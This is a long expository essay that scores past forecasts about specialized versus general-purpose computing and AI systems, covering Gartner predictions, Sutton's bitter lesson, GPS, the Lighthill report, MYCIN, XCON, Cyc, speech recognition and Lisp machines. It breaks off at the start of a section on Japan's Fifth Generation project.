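# Specialized versus general-purpose systems: the track record of forecasts

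## How a forecast about specialized systems can be scored

A specialized system is a machine or program designed or trained for one task or one narrow field, such as a chess program or a chip that only decodes video. A general-purpose system does many different tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Since the 1970s, engineers and AI researchers have repeatedly forecast that specialized systems would beat general ones in computing, software, robotics and, recently, machine learning. The current version concerns AI as a whole. Some people expect AI to remain a collection of separate services, each with a bounded job, while others expect a few very broad models to take over most of the work. Past forecasts could help in judging these views, but they are hard to score because both sides can often cite the same product as an example.

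Vanderbilt Health, a hospital system in Nashville, added an AI assistant to the website where patients write to their doctors. The assistant asks a few follow-up questions, about a new symptom or a medication for example, and drafts a fuller message that the patient can edit or ignore. It gives no medical advice. It runs on a large language model from OpenAI, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce text on any subject. With each patient's question, the hospital's software looks up triage protocols and routing instructions and sends them to the model, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. This doesn't change the model itself. According to the hospital, the added layer makes the tool a Vanderbilt product "rather than a generic chatbot".

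*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that runs on Qwen3-235B, a general model. Within five months, 1,028 staff had used it. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that many hospitals are now rolling out assistants built on general models.

In April 2025 the market research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 organizations would use small, task-specific AI models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models. A message that passes through Vanderbilt's assistant could count either for or against this forecast. It seems to count against, because the model is large and general. But Gartner also wrote that companies can create "specialized models" from general ones by retrieval or further training, and under that wording the same message counts in favor.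 With enough hospitals like Vanderbilt, the forecast could come true under one definition and fail under the other, even though people built and used the same systems.

### Method, model and product

The confusion clears up once we specify whether "general" describes the method used to build a system, the trained model that results, or the product that users get.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017, used a general method. It learned both chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy, according to a 2026 essay at the economics site Econlib. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a general model. The same trained program translated, summarized or answered questions, depending on what the user typed. Vanderbilt's assistant is a specialized product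 built on a general model.

The number of models inside a product also doesn't show how broad the product is. Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* describes ChatEHR, which connects AI to patient records through a router that can access a variety of models. Most of those models are probably general, but the platform serves one hospital's work. Methods, models and products can therefore move in opposite directions. An industry might converge on a single method and a handful of models while its products multiply and get narrower. A forecast of "more specialization" would then be right about products and wrong about methods and models.

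### Training, fine-tuning and transfer

A model of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion. To train a model, a computer repeatedly runs through examples, compares the model's output with the desired output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a long time, each model was usually trained for one task. Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, mentions predicting house prices and playing chess as typical single tasks in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*.

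Foundation models break with that practice because their makers train them once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, which says the training generally uses "self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, the correct answers come from the data itself. The model predicts the next word of a sentence, and its prediction is compared with the actual word. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so the training data can include a large part of the public web.

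*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) counts training data as broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A general scrape of the web meets this test, but a collection of weather data does not. Cases in between, such as a model that only writes software, are harder to classify, and the paper acknowledges that no available definition is fully satisfying. Because specialization is a matter of degree, a forecast that depends on a sharp line between specialized and general systems is hard to score.

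Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples for a particular use. Unlike retrieval, it changes the model's parameters. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, compared medically fine-tuned models with their base models and found that fine-tuning helped on most of the health datasets. A newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, narrowly beat one of the medical models on one part of the suite, with a win rate of 0.559 against 0.552, but lost to it on open-ended questions, 0.413 against 0.476. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base shows whether fine-tuning works, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs a comparison with the newest general model, and that result can change with the next release.

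The distinction between retrieval and fine-tuning can also be used to classify cases like Vanderbilt's. A model that further training has narrowed to one field counts as specialized, whatever model it started from. If a company has only given a general model documents and instructions, the product is specialized but the model is still general.

Transfer is improvement on one task from training on others. To measure it, researchers can train one model on task B alone and another on tasks A and B, then test both on B. The second model's gain over the first is the transfer, which is negative if the second model scores lower. Negative transfer can happen when the tasks require conflicting changes to the same parameters. When transfer is large, the builder of a specialized model can match a general model's gain on each task only by training on all the other tasks too. When it is negative, the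 specialized model keeps an advantage that training the general model on more tasks will not remove.

A model's ability to do many tasks does not prove that training on one task helps it with others. According to Ng, laboratories now improve a general model at one programming language or one area of finance by finding or generating a lot of data on that subject. They teach it to use a web browser by building simulated environments where it practices a narrow set of tasks. A model might become very general through hundreds of these separate efforts, each of which helps little with the others.

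### What the bitter lesson covers

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wrote the best-known argument for generality in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which can put more computing power to use end up far ahead of the alternatives, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can get ahead only by building in human knowledge of the subject. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, the available power grows massively, and methods that can use it gain the advantage. Sutton names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

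In his account, researchers first build their own understanding into a program, which is satisfying and helps in the short term. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even obstruct further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning. This happened in chess, where massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and again in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers likewise gave up hand-designed features for neural networks.

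Look at what actually won, though. The 1997 chess machine was IBM's Deep Blue. It ran on chess chips and could do nothing except play chess, and Sutton himself mentions its "special hardware and software". The speech recognizers recognized speech. In all four histories both sides entered specialized systems, and the side with the more general method won. Somebody could accept every word of the essay and still expect the world to run on thousands of separate models, each of which learns from its own data by the same general method. A neural network that learns from weather data alone obeys the bitter lesson perfectly well. (The no free lunch theorem, by which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems, is about methods too.)

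The view that one model should do everything also requires the premise that training on many tasks together makes a model better at each of them, or at least no worse for the same money. Sutton does not make this claim about transfer.

Sutton's lesson has held up well since 2019 as a claim about methods. The Econlib essay gives the example of language, where earlier programs relied on grammatical rules, while GPT-3 and its successors rely on generic designs and vast amounts of data and computing power. The fit is imperfect because Sutton wanted systems that make their own discoveries rather than merely contain human ones, and a model trained on the public web contains many human discoveries.

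### The scoring rule

A forecast can be scored if six things are recorded: its date, its author, the claim (with the level it applies to), the time horizon, the measure and the verdict. The entries for the April 2025 forecast are below.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | April 9, 2025 |
| Author | Gartner, which sells research and advice to corporate technology buyers |
| Claim | Organizations will use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as general-purpose language models (level: model) |
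| Horizon | "By 2027", which could mean the beginning or the end of that year |
| Measure | Share of use, by volume |
| Verdict | Still open in December 2026 |

Choosing a measure is the hardest part of scoring a forecast. The measure may be quality, resource use or breadth. Quality is how well a system does the task, and it depends on whose task is tested. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians preferred a specialist tool to three general models, on questions that came mostly from that tool's own users. Resource use is the money, time or electricity needed to reach a given quality. A specialized system can be worse on quality and still be the sensible purchase. Part of Gartner's reasoning in April 2025 was that small models answer faster and need less computing power. Breadth is the number of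 different tasks that one system handles acceptably.

People count share of use, seemingly the simplest measure, in at least three ways. Gartner's *3 Bold and Actionable Predictions for the Future of GenAI* (2025) counts models. It predicts that by 2027 more than half of the generative models that enterprises use will be specific to an industry or a business function, up from about 1% in 2023. If a company sends a million requests a day to one general model and a thousand a day to each of nine fine-tuned ones, 90% of its models are specialized, but they handle less than 1% of its requests.

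A forecast can also be scored on spending, but the result depends on whether growth or totals are compared. In July 2026 Gartner (2026) projected that spending on domain-specific and other specialized generative models would grow 210% that year, against 104% for general foundation models. Spending on general models would still be far higher, at $23.4 billion to $4.9 billion, though the ratio would fall from about seven to one in 2025 to about five to one.

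The exact wording and date of a forecast also need recording, because forecasts change. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) named 2028 as the year when over half of enterprise models would be domain-specific, explicitly including models that companies had merely fine-tuned. Gartner's page with the 2027 deadline is dated six weeks later, in December 2025. In early 2028, a reader could find that the forecast for 2027 had failed while the one for 2028 was not yet due.

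A forecast gets one of four verdicts. It held if the measure matched the forecast by the horizon and has continued to match it. It held for a time if it came true but the result later reversed. It failed if the horizon passed and the measure did not match. It is still open if the horizon has not passed or the evidence is inconclusive. A vague forecast can be judged when all reasonable readings of it turn out true, or all turn out false, which is a sensible standard from Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019).

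Without a deadline, the forecast "general methods will ultimately win" can never be proved wrong, because a defender can always ask for more time, while "no general system will ever do this" can be proved wrong on any day. It is fairest to score both as of a stated date and note that neither had a deadline.

Sutton argued in 2019 that, in the long run, general methods that exploit computation overtake methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. His claim was about methods and had no deadline, and it had held up as of December 2026.

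### How far such a record can be trusted

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, met most of the difficulties of scoring forecasts while investigating whether AI's history of hype should make people discount newer ones. Muehlhauser (2016) read famous predictions in their original publications, and some of them looked different in context. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. People still quote this as a prediction of human-level AI by 1980, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. His claim about what machines could do became famous, while his separate claim about which jobs they would be used for did not. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky making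 an even bolder prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and a colleague who had worked with the reporter said that many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context.

Collections of past forecasts also overrepresent famous ones. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by a single interviewer in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had mostly included forecasts that were easy to find. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests that opinion at the time was much more cautious. About 42% of them thought human-level machines were more than 50 years away, and 27% expected them within 20. Skeptics may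 also have had less reason to publish forecasts. Collections of forecasts about specialized systems very likely have the same bias, because people repeat a well-known engineer's confident mistake for decades but not a dull, correct remark in a trade journal. The share of failures in a list of famous forecasts is therefore a poor estimate of how often forecasts about specialized systems fail.

Many old forecasts are hard to score for simpler reasons. Muehlhauser contrasts a usable forecast from 1977, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, with one from 1964, that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The second can't be scored because it is unclear what counts as reliable. Forecasters also seldom stated how confident they were, and being right half the time is a respectable result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one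 for someone who claimed 90%. There is also usually no baseline to show whether a forecast was hard. For example, anyone could have predicted in 1990 that some specialized chips would still be on sale in 2000.

The last problem is hindsight, which careful reading does not remove. Muehlhauser observes that people tend to list prescient-looking forecasts if they think long-range forecasting works and embarrassing ones if they don't, choosing their cases after learning the outcomes. He judged that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of the AI methods of the time was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but admitted he would never know what he would have thought of it without knowing what happened over the next 50 years. One partial remedy is to record the reasoning behind a forecast separately from its outcome and check both, since a forecaster can be right about which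 system wins but wrong about why.

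## Expert systems and general problem solvers, 1957 to the 1990s

Most AI programs of the 1950s did one thing, such as playing checkers or proving theorems in logic. In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began writing the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that kept its problem-solving method separate from the description of any particular problem. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes an early version. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

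Twenty years later, attention in AI had moved to narrow programs built on expert knowledge, and for about a decade those were the programs that made money.

### How GPS worked and where it stalled

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal and chose an action that would reduce a difference between them. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal.

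In one puzzle, a monkey is in a room with a box, and bananas hang out of reach. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, traces the puzzle to tasks that a real chimpanzee named Sultan had solved. The user specifies the positions of the monkey and the box, and what the monkey is holding. The user also lists the possible actions (walking, pushing the box, climbing it and grabbing the bananas) and states what each one requires and changes.

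GPS compares the start with the goal and finds that the monkey's hand is empty. Grabbing the bananas would fix that, but it requires the monkey to be on the box and the box to be under the bananas. The box is in the wrong place, so the program selects pushing. Pushing requires the monkey to be beside the box, so the program selects walking, which requires nothing further. It can now carry out the whole plan, in which the monkey walks to the box, pushes it under the bananas, climbs onto it and grabs them.

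The same code could work on other puzzles, because nothing in the procedure is specific to monkeys. But a person had to choose the facts, actions and differences for each new puzzle, and a poor choice could make an easy puzzle unsolvable. George Ernst and Newell were working on this difficulty by 1967, as the title of their paper *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* indicates. Means-ends analysis also does badly when the solution requires undoing earlier progress. In a sliding-tile puzzle, for example, the player often has to move tiles that are already in place to get the last one in.

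The biggest obstacle for the General Problem Solver (GPS) was the number of possibilities. With ten available actions at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> different sequences of 20 steps. A good table of differences between the current state and the goal rules out most of them, but for a real problem, such as diagnosing an infection, a person had to specify which differences matter, because GPS had no built-in information about this.

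### Lighthill's forecast

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside AI, for advice on the growing number of grant applications in the field. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey the next year, with replies from other scientists, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

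Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at specific jobs, such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. He put category B between them and called it "Building Robots", although much of it was software. Its machines and programs imitated human abilities, such as hand-eye coordination or common-sense problem solving, in a tiny artificial world like a tabletop with colored blocks. Category B included research on general problem solvers. In his view, the justification for this category was that it would provide useful results to A and C and unify the field.

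He thought it was doing neither. General programs ran into what he called the combinatorial explosion, the growth in possible sequences that had hampered GPS, and their performance on actual problems "has always been disappointing". The successful programs used a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that worked out the structure of a molecule from the masses of its fragments. He also compared AI with ordinary engineering, which was hard to beat. A British firm's automatic landing system, built with classical control technology, already landed aircraft better than human pilots did, and the regulator had demanded evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million.

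Lighthill based his forecast for the next 25 years on this. He expected applied work to become "increasingly specialised" and move closer to the industries that used it. This had already happened in computer-aided design, where general research came first and particular industries then developed their own versions. He also expected that general robots would keep falling short, that category B would lose prestige and then funding, and that the field would split. He reported that people who had studied general problem solvers commonly concluded that nobody should expect highly general systems with large knowledge bases in the 20th century. Some respected scientists had written to him predicting the opposite, including an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s.

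Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected in the same volume that category B was basic research with its own aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior. He doubted that categories A and C could flourish without it. On this view, a lack of useful products in 1972 was weak evidence against the work.

Lighthill's forecast was also partly self-fulfilling. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the British government used the report as its basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities. The later decline of general AI research in Britain is therefore weak evidence that Lighthill had judged its prospects correctly. The United States is a better test, and researchers there also moved away from general systems. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, later wrote that the field switched from general problem solvers to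 expert programs during the 1970s, partly because building general systems was "very hard".

### Feigenbaum's knowledge principle and MYCIN

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, had reached a similar view while helping to build DENDRAL. In a 1977 paper, *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that an expert program's power comes more from its specific knowledge than from its general reasoning procedure. He later called this the knowledge principle. A chemist's rule about which fragments can occur together lets the program eliminate thousands of candidate molecules without examining them, while a better general search procedure would still have to examine many of them.

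Newell, who admitted to being a partisan in some of these disputes, accepted that AI had moved toward knowledge but doubted that search had gone away. He wrote that search kept appearing in the new programs, except where the problems were very easy relative to the knowledge the programs had been given.

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes about 200 if-then rules, and the system had almost 500 by 1978. One rule was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

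The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Suppose MYCIN's record for a patient gives 1.0 for gram-negative, 0.8 for rod-shaped and 0.6 for aerobic. All three are above the threshold of 0.2, so the rule applies, or "fires". The program takes the weakest condition, 0.6, as its certainty in the premise as a whole and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8:

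min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, it closes half of the remaining gap to 1, and the total becomes 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

MYCIN selected its rules by working backward. Choosing a drug required the organism's identity, so the program searched for rules that concluded something about identity, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and it prompted the doctor for information along the way. GPS had worked back from the bananas in much the same way. MYCIN added several hundred pieces of medical knowledge, which is good evidence for Feigenbaum's principle. The MYCIN team later removed the medical rules and reused the reasoning procedure for other subjects, under the name EMYCIN. In the terms used for AlphaZero, the method was fairly general and each finished system was specialized.

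### A blinded test against specialists

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the computer. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) corrected this in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case, and the researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them.

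| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
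| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best Stanford specialist received 50. With only ten cases, this supports the claim that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but hardly that it was better. The low scores also show how much the experts disagreed. In one case, four judges faulted MYCIN for giving penicillin alone, while the other four had prescribed the same treatment. MYCIN also compared well at avoiding unnecessary drugs. Like MYCIN, the doctors who treated the patients missed no treatable organism, but in eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

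The test covered one decision in one disease. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept MYCIN, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. The program never went into routine clinical use.

### XCON and the business boom

The commercial case for expert systems came from XCON, originally called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers in a huge number of configurations, and each order needed the right cables, cabinets and power supplies. After two failed attempts with conventional programming, Digital turned in 1978 to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His program went into service in 1981 and chose among tens of thousands of parts. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, it was for several years the only commercial expert system that companies could use to judge the technology's worth.

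By 1986 XCON was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, with estimated savings of $10 million a year. DuPont's systems saved an average of about $100,000 a year each, so XCON's savings were far from typical.

XCON needed little search, because at almost every step its rules determined what to do next. It fits Newell's exception, since its problem was easy for a program with that much knowledge. It also had no general-purpose rival. Digital's alternative was to have people check the orders, so the savings show that a specialized program could save money over manual checking, but not how it would have compared with a capable general program.

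### Why the boom ended

During the boom, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) warned in *Expert Systems* of "unrealistic expectations" and compared them with the results of actual projects. Rules took a lot of work to keep up to date. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, largely because Digital kept introducing new products. Each new rule could also interfere with old ones, since any rule might fire when its conditions were met.

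The systems were also brittle. They failed badly just outside their field and gave no warning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an example in his 1984 paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration long before that. MYCIN had no rules about patients dying during treatment, because no one on the project had needed to write any.

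Experts also had knowledge they couldn't put into words. A specialist could explain why a certain stain suggested a certain organism, but might be unable to say what made one patient look sicker than another. Feigenbaum himself called extracting knowledge from experts a bottleneck. The standard technique was the interview, which produced only what the expert could state.

By the early 1990s many companies had abandoned their expert systems, and the market for Lisp machines, computers designed to run AI software, had collapsed. Rule-based programs survived where the rules were explicit and changed slowly, often as an ordinary part of business software.

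### Cyc, or writing down common sense

Expert systems fail outside their fields because they lack the general knowledge that a person would use there. Douglas Lenat thought this brittleness could be fixed, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand. It was based at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's program to build intelligent computers. The entries were facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, for example that a person can't be in two places at once, or that dead people stop buying things. In principle, a medical program connected to Cyc could then conclude that a cure that takes two weeks is useless to a patient who will die in two days.

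In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum kept the knowledge principle and added that a program facing unexpected situations needs broad knowledge as well as deep knowledge of its own field. The plan was to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand for about ten years, after which it would have enough to learn mainly by reading.

That changeover never came. Cyc's staff kept adding entries for decades, and the company that took over the project sold it to government agencies and businesses for particular applications. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of Cyc, the project produced about 30 million entries and took about 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. The forecast that hand-written common sense would produce a general system able to teach itself was wrong. Its failure counts against writing the knowledge by hand much more than against the goal of a general system,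 because the hand-coding never reached the point where reading could take over. The economist Robin Hanson has used Cyc in an argument about how AI would develop.

### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, hand-built knowledge competed with learning from data. Lighthill had called the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He thought programs could learn to recognize words from examples only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits, and he again blamed the combinatorial explosion.

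The DARPA contest that Sutton cites ran from 1971 to 1976. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon, had separate modules for sounds, words, grammar and meaning, each built on what its designers knew about that part of language. Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, combined all the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one large network and searched it for the path that best matched the recording. Harpy won, understanding about 95% of test sentences with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. People had written much of Harpy's dictionary and grammar by hand, so Sutton oversimplifies a little when he calls this a victory for statistics.

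The clearer case is the work of Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recorded sound *A*, the system looks for the word sequence *W* with the highest value of

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first term is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, which the researchers estimated from recordings. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which they estimated by counting short word sequences in a large body of text. "Over there" and "over their" sound the same, but "over there" is far more common at the end of a sentence, so the system can use the counts to choose between them without a linguist having to write a rule.

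This still leaves an enormous number of possibilities. IBM's researchers used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a series of jumps between states, each roughly a piece of a sound. With 10 states and 100 time slices, about a second of speech, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible paths. But the model assumes that the next jump depends only on the current state, so the computer can keep just the best path into each state at each time slice, which takes about 10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. The assumption is false as a description of language, but it removes the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill thought would stop learning methods.

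By the mid-1980s, IBM's Tangora system could take dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary if the speaker had first trained the system and paused between words. In 1988, Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, could recognize continuous speech from speakers who had not trained it, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In 1997, 25 years after Lighthill wrote his report, Dragon Systems sold software that let ordinary computer users dictate at normal speed.

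As in Sutton's other cases, the general method had won without producing a general model. Dragon even sold separate versions for doctors and lawyers.

### Verdicts

| Entry | Lighthill | Feigenbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Written in July 1972, published in 1973 | 1977 |
| Claim | Applied AI will become more specialized, and general-purpose programs will keep disappointing (level: model) | A program's power comes from specific knowledge more than from general reasoning (level: method) |
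| Horizon | 25 years, to 1997 | None |
| Measure | Which programs succeed on practical problems | Whether added knowledge or better reasoning procedures bring the larger gains |
| Verdict for the 1980s | Held | Held |
| Long-run verdict, as of December 2026 | Held for a time | Held for knowledge as such; held for a time for rules written by hand |

Lighthill's forecast was good over the period he chose, and he declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. The scientists who told him that an all-purpose intelligence would arrive in the 1980s were wrong, and Simon's forecast about chess was off by 30 years. General systems did not outdo specialized ones until after 2000, with models such as GPT-3. These models are neural networks, and Lighthill had put research on neural networks in category C and had seen some promise in it. The general systems therefore grew partly out of work he had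 defended, but they used learning methods he had expected to fail on anything larger than the ten digits.

Feigenbaum's principle should be judged separately from the method that came with it, which was to interview specialists and write a separate set of rules for each field. GPT-3 contains far more knowledge than any expert system did, and its predecessors, which contained less, were much weaker, roughly as he would have predicted. But GPT-3 acquired that knowledge by training on text about thousands of subjects at once. Feigenbaum's method had already lost most of its commercial appeal by the early 1990s, well before any general model was available to replace it.

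## Special-purpose computers and chips, 1979 to 2026

Many expert systems of the 1980s ran on special-purpose computers. Most of the programs were written in Lisp, a language that John McCarthy created in 1958 for manipulating lists of symbols, which ordinary computers ran slowly. In 1974 researchers at MIT's AI laboratory started designing a machine to run Lisp, and one of them, Tom Knight, described a working version in his 1979 thesis. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), soon sold such machines, and Xerox and Texas Instruments followed. By 1993 the market for them had almost disappeared.

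A generation later, specialized hardware came back, and companies now buy millions of chips designed for neural networks. Much of the difference between the two periods is due to how fast ordinary processors were improving in each.

### What a Lisp machine did differently

*Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, lists three complaints Knight had about the PDP-10, the computer that the MIT laboratory shared. Its 18-bit addresses limited a Lisp program to 2<sup>18</sup> (about 262,000) words of memory, too few for a large expert system. Because many people used it at once, nobody had enough computing power for interactive programming tools. Compiled Lisp also took up too much memory. A short factorial program needed 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on Knight's machine.

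The commercial machines also checked data types in hardware. A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the computer has to check what two values are before adding them. An ordinary processor doesn't track types, so a Lisp program running on one needed extra instructions to read and remove the label attached to each value before adding, and then to label the result. Programmers who wanted speed could turn the checks off, but then adding a number to a list might produce nonsense instead of an error message.

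In *Symbolics Architecture* (1987), David Moon, a founder of Symbolics, described the company's solution, in which every word in memory carried a few extra bits, called a tag, that recorded its type. To add two values, the processor fetched both, added them as if they were integers and checked their tags, all in one clock cycle. It kept the sum if both were integers and otherwise discarded it and switched to a slower routine. The check therefore took no extra time, and the tags needed only about 10% more memory.

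Moon compared a Symbolics 3640 with two ordinary machines whose clock cycles were about equally long. On a Lisp test program, the 3640 was 2.1 times as fast as a Motorola 68020 processor. It was 1.75 or 3.9 times as fast as a VAX, a popular minicomputer from Digital Equipment Corporation, depending on which version of Lisp the VAX was running. The ordinary machines had their error checks turned off, which improved their results. On a Fortran test, the VAX was 1.8 times as fast as the 3640.

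Moon warned readers not to take such figures very seriously, but the two VAX results come from identical hardware. Better software alone therefore made the VAX more than twice as fast at Lisp, which is about the same speedup that the special hardware had over the 68020.

### What the makers expected

In *Lisp Machines Come Out Of The Lab* (1983), LMI's marketing director, Creeger, wrote that traditional computers could not run Lisp well enough for it to be an efficient commercial tool. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, claimed that a programmer would be ten times as productive on its machines as on the alternatives.

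Moon's forecast was more careful. He expected conventional hardware to "always be a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because it had a larger market. He expected software on Lisp machines to stay a couple of years ahead of software elsewhere because Lisp machines gave programmers better tools. He pointed out that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost, while disks and power supplies cost the same for everyone. On this view, a buyer would accept a somewhat outdated processor in return for much better software.

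### Prices, sales and the workstation

In 1985 a Symbolics 3675 cost $129,900 after a $55,500 "Christmas discount," according to a sales quote posted online in *Christmas Special* (jjwiseman, 2005). By 1988 the company's 3600 series ranged from $36,000 to $125,000. Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations, starting at $14,000, that ran Lisp well enough for software development. Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988. One industry newsletter estimated that there were about 7,000 Lisp machines in the world.

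Part of the competition came from Symbolics's former staff. In 1983 the company laid off a group of programmers who were writing a Lisp for ordinary computers. They helped found Lucid, whose Lisp Moon later ran on the 68020. At Stanford, Steenkiste and Hennessy adapted a Lisp compiler to a general-purpose processor with a small set of simple, fast instructions (*LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor*).

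Dan Weinreb, another Symbolics founder, considered the resulting systems "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". He adds in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* that workstation makers could use processors from Intel, Motorola and IBM that kept getting faster and cheaper, while Symbolics struggled to keep up. Workstations also ran a growing stock of Unix software. A company that bought one for a Lisp application could use it for other work too, so software firms had little reason to write products for Lisp machines. Symbolics had counted on such products, but by Weinreb's account only one firm, the design-software maker ICAD, ever sold one that ran only on Symbolics computers.

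Demand for Lisp collapsed, and general workstations won most of what remained. Research money from DARPA shrank, expert systems went out of fashion, and Symbolics had signed long leases on buildings it didn't need. Lucid, which sold Lisp software for general workstations, also did poorly, with revenue that peaked at about $5 million. It should have done much better if those workstations had simply taken over a healthy Lisp market.

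The hardware gap closed, though some people at Symbolics disputed this at the time. Withington (1991), in *The Lisp Machine*, argued that Lisp machines still matched or beat the newest general processors on Lisp, even though their small market kept their chips a few generations behind. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. By 1999 its software ran on a general-purpose Alpha processor that emulated the old hardware step by step, at about the speed of the fastest chips Symbolics had made.

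### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year, roughly $400 million project to build a new kind of computer for AI. The planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. They expected machines that ran these searches on many processors in parallel to replace conventional computers in the 1990s.

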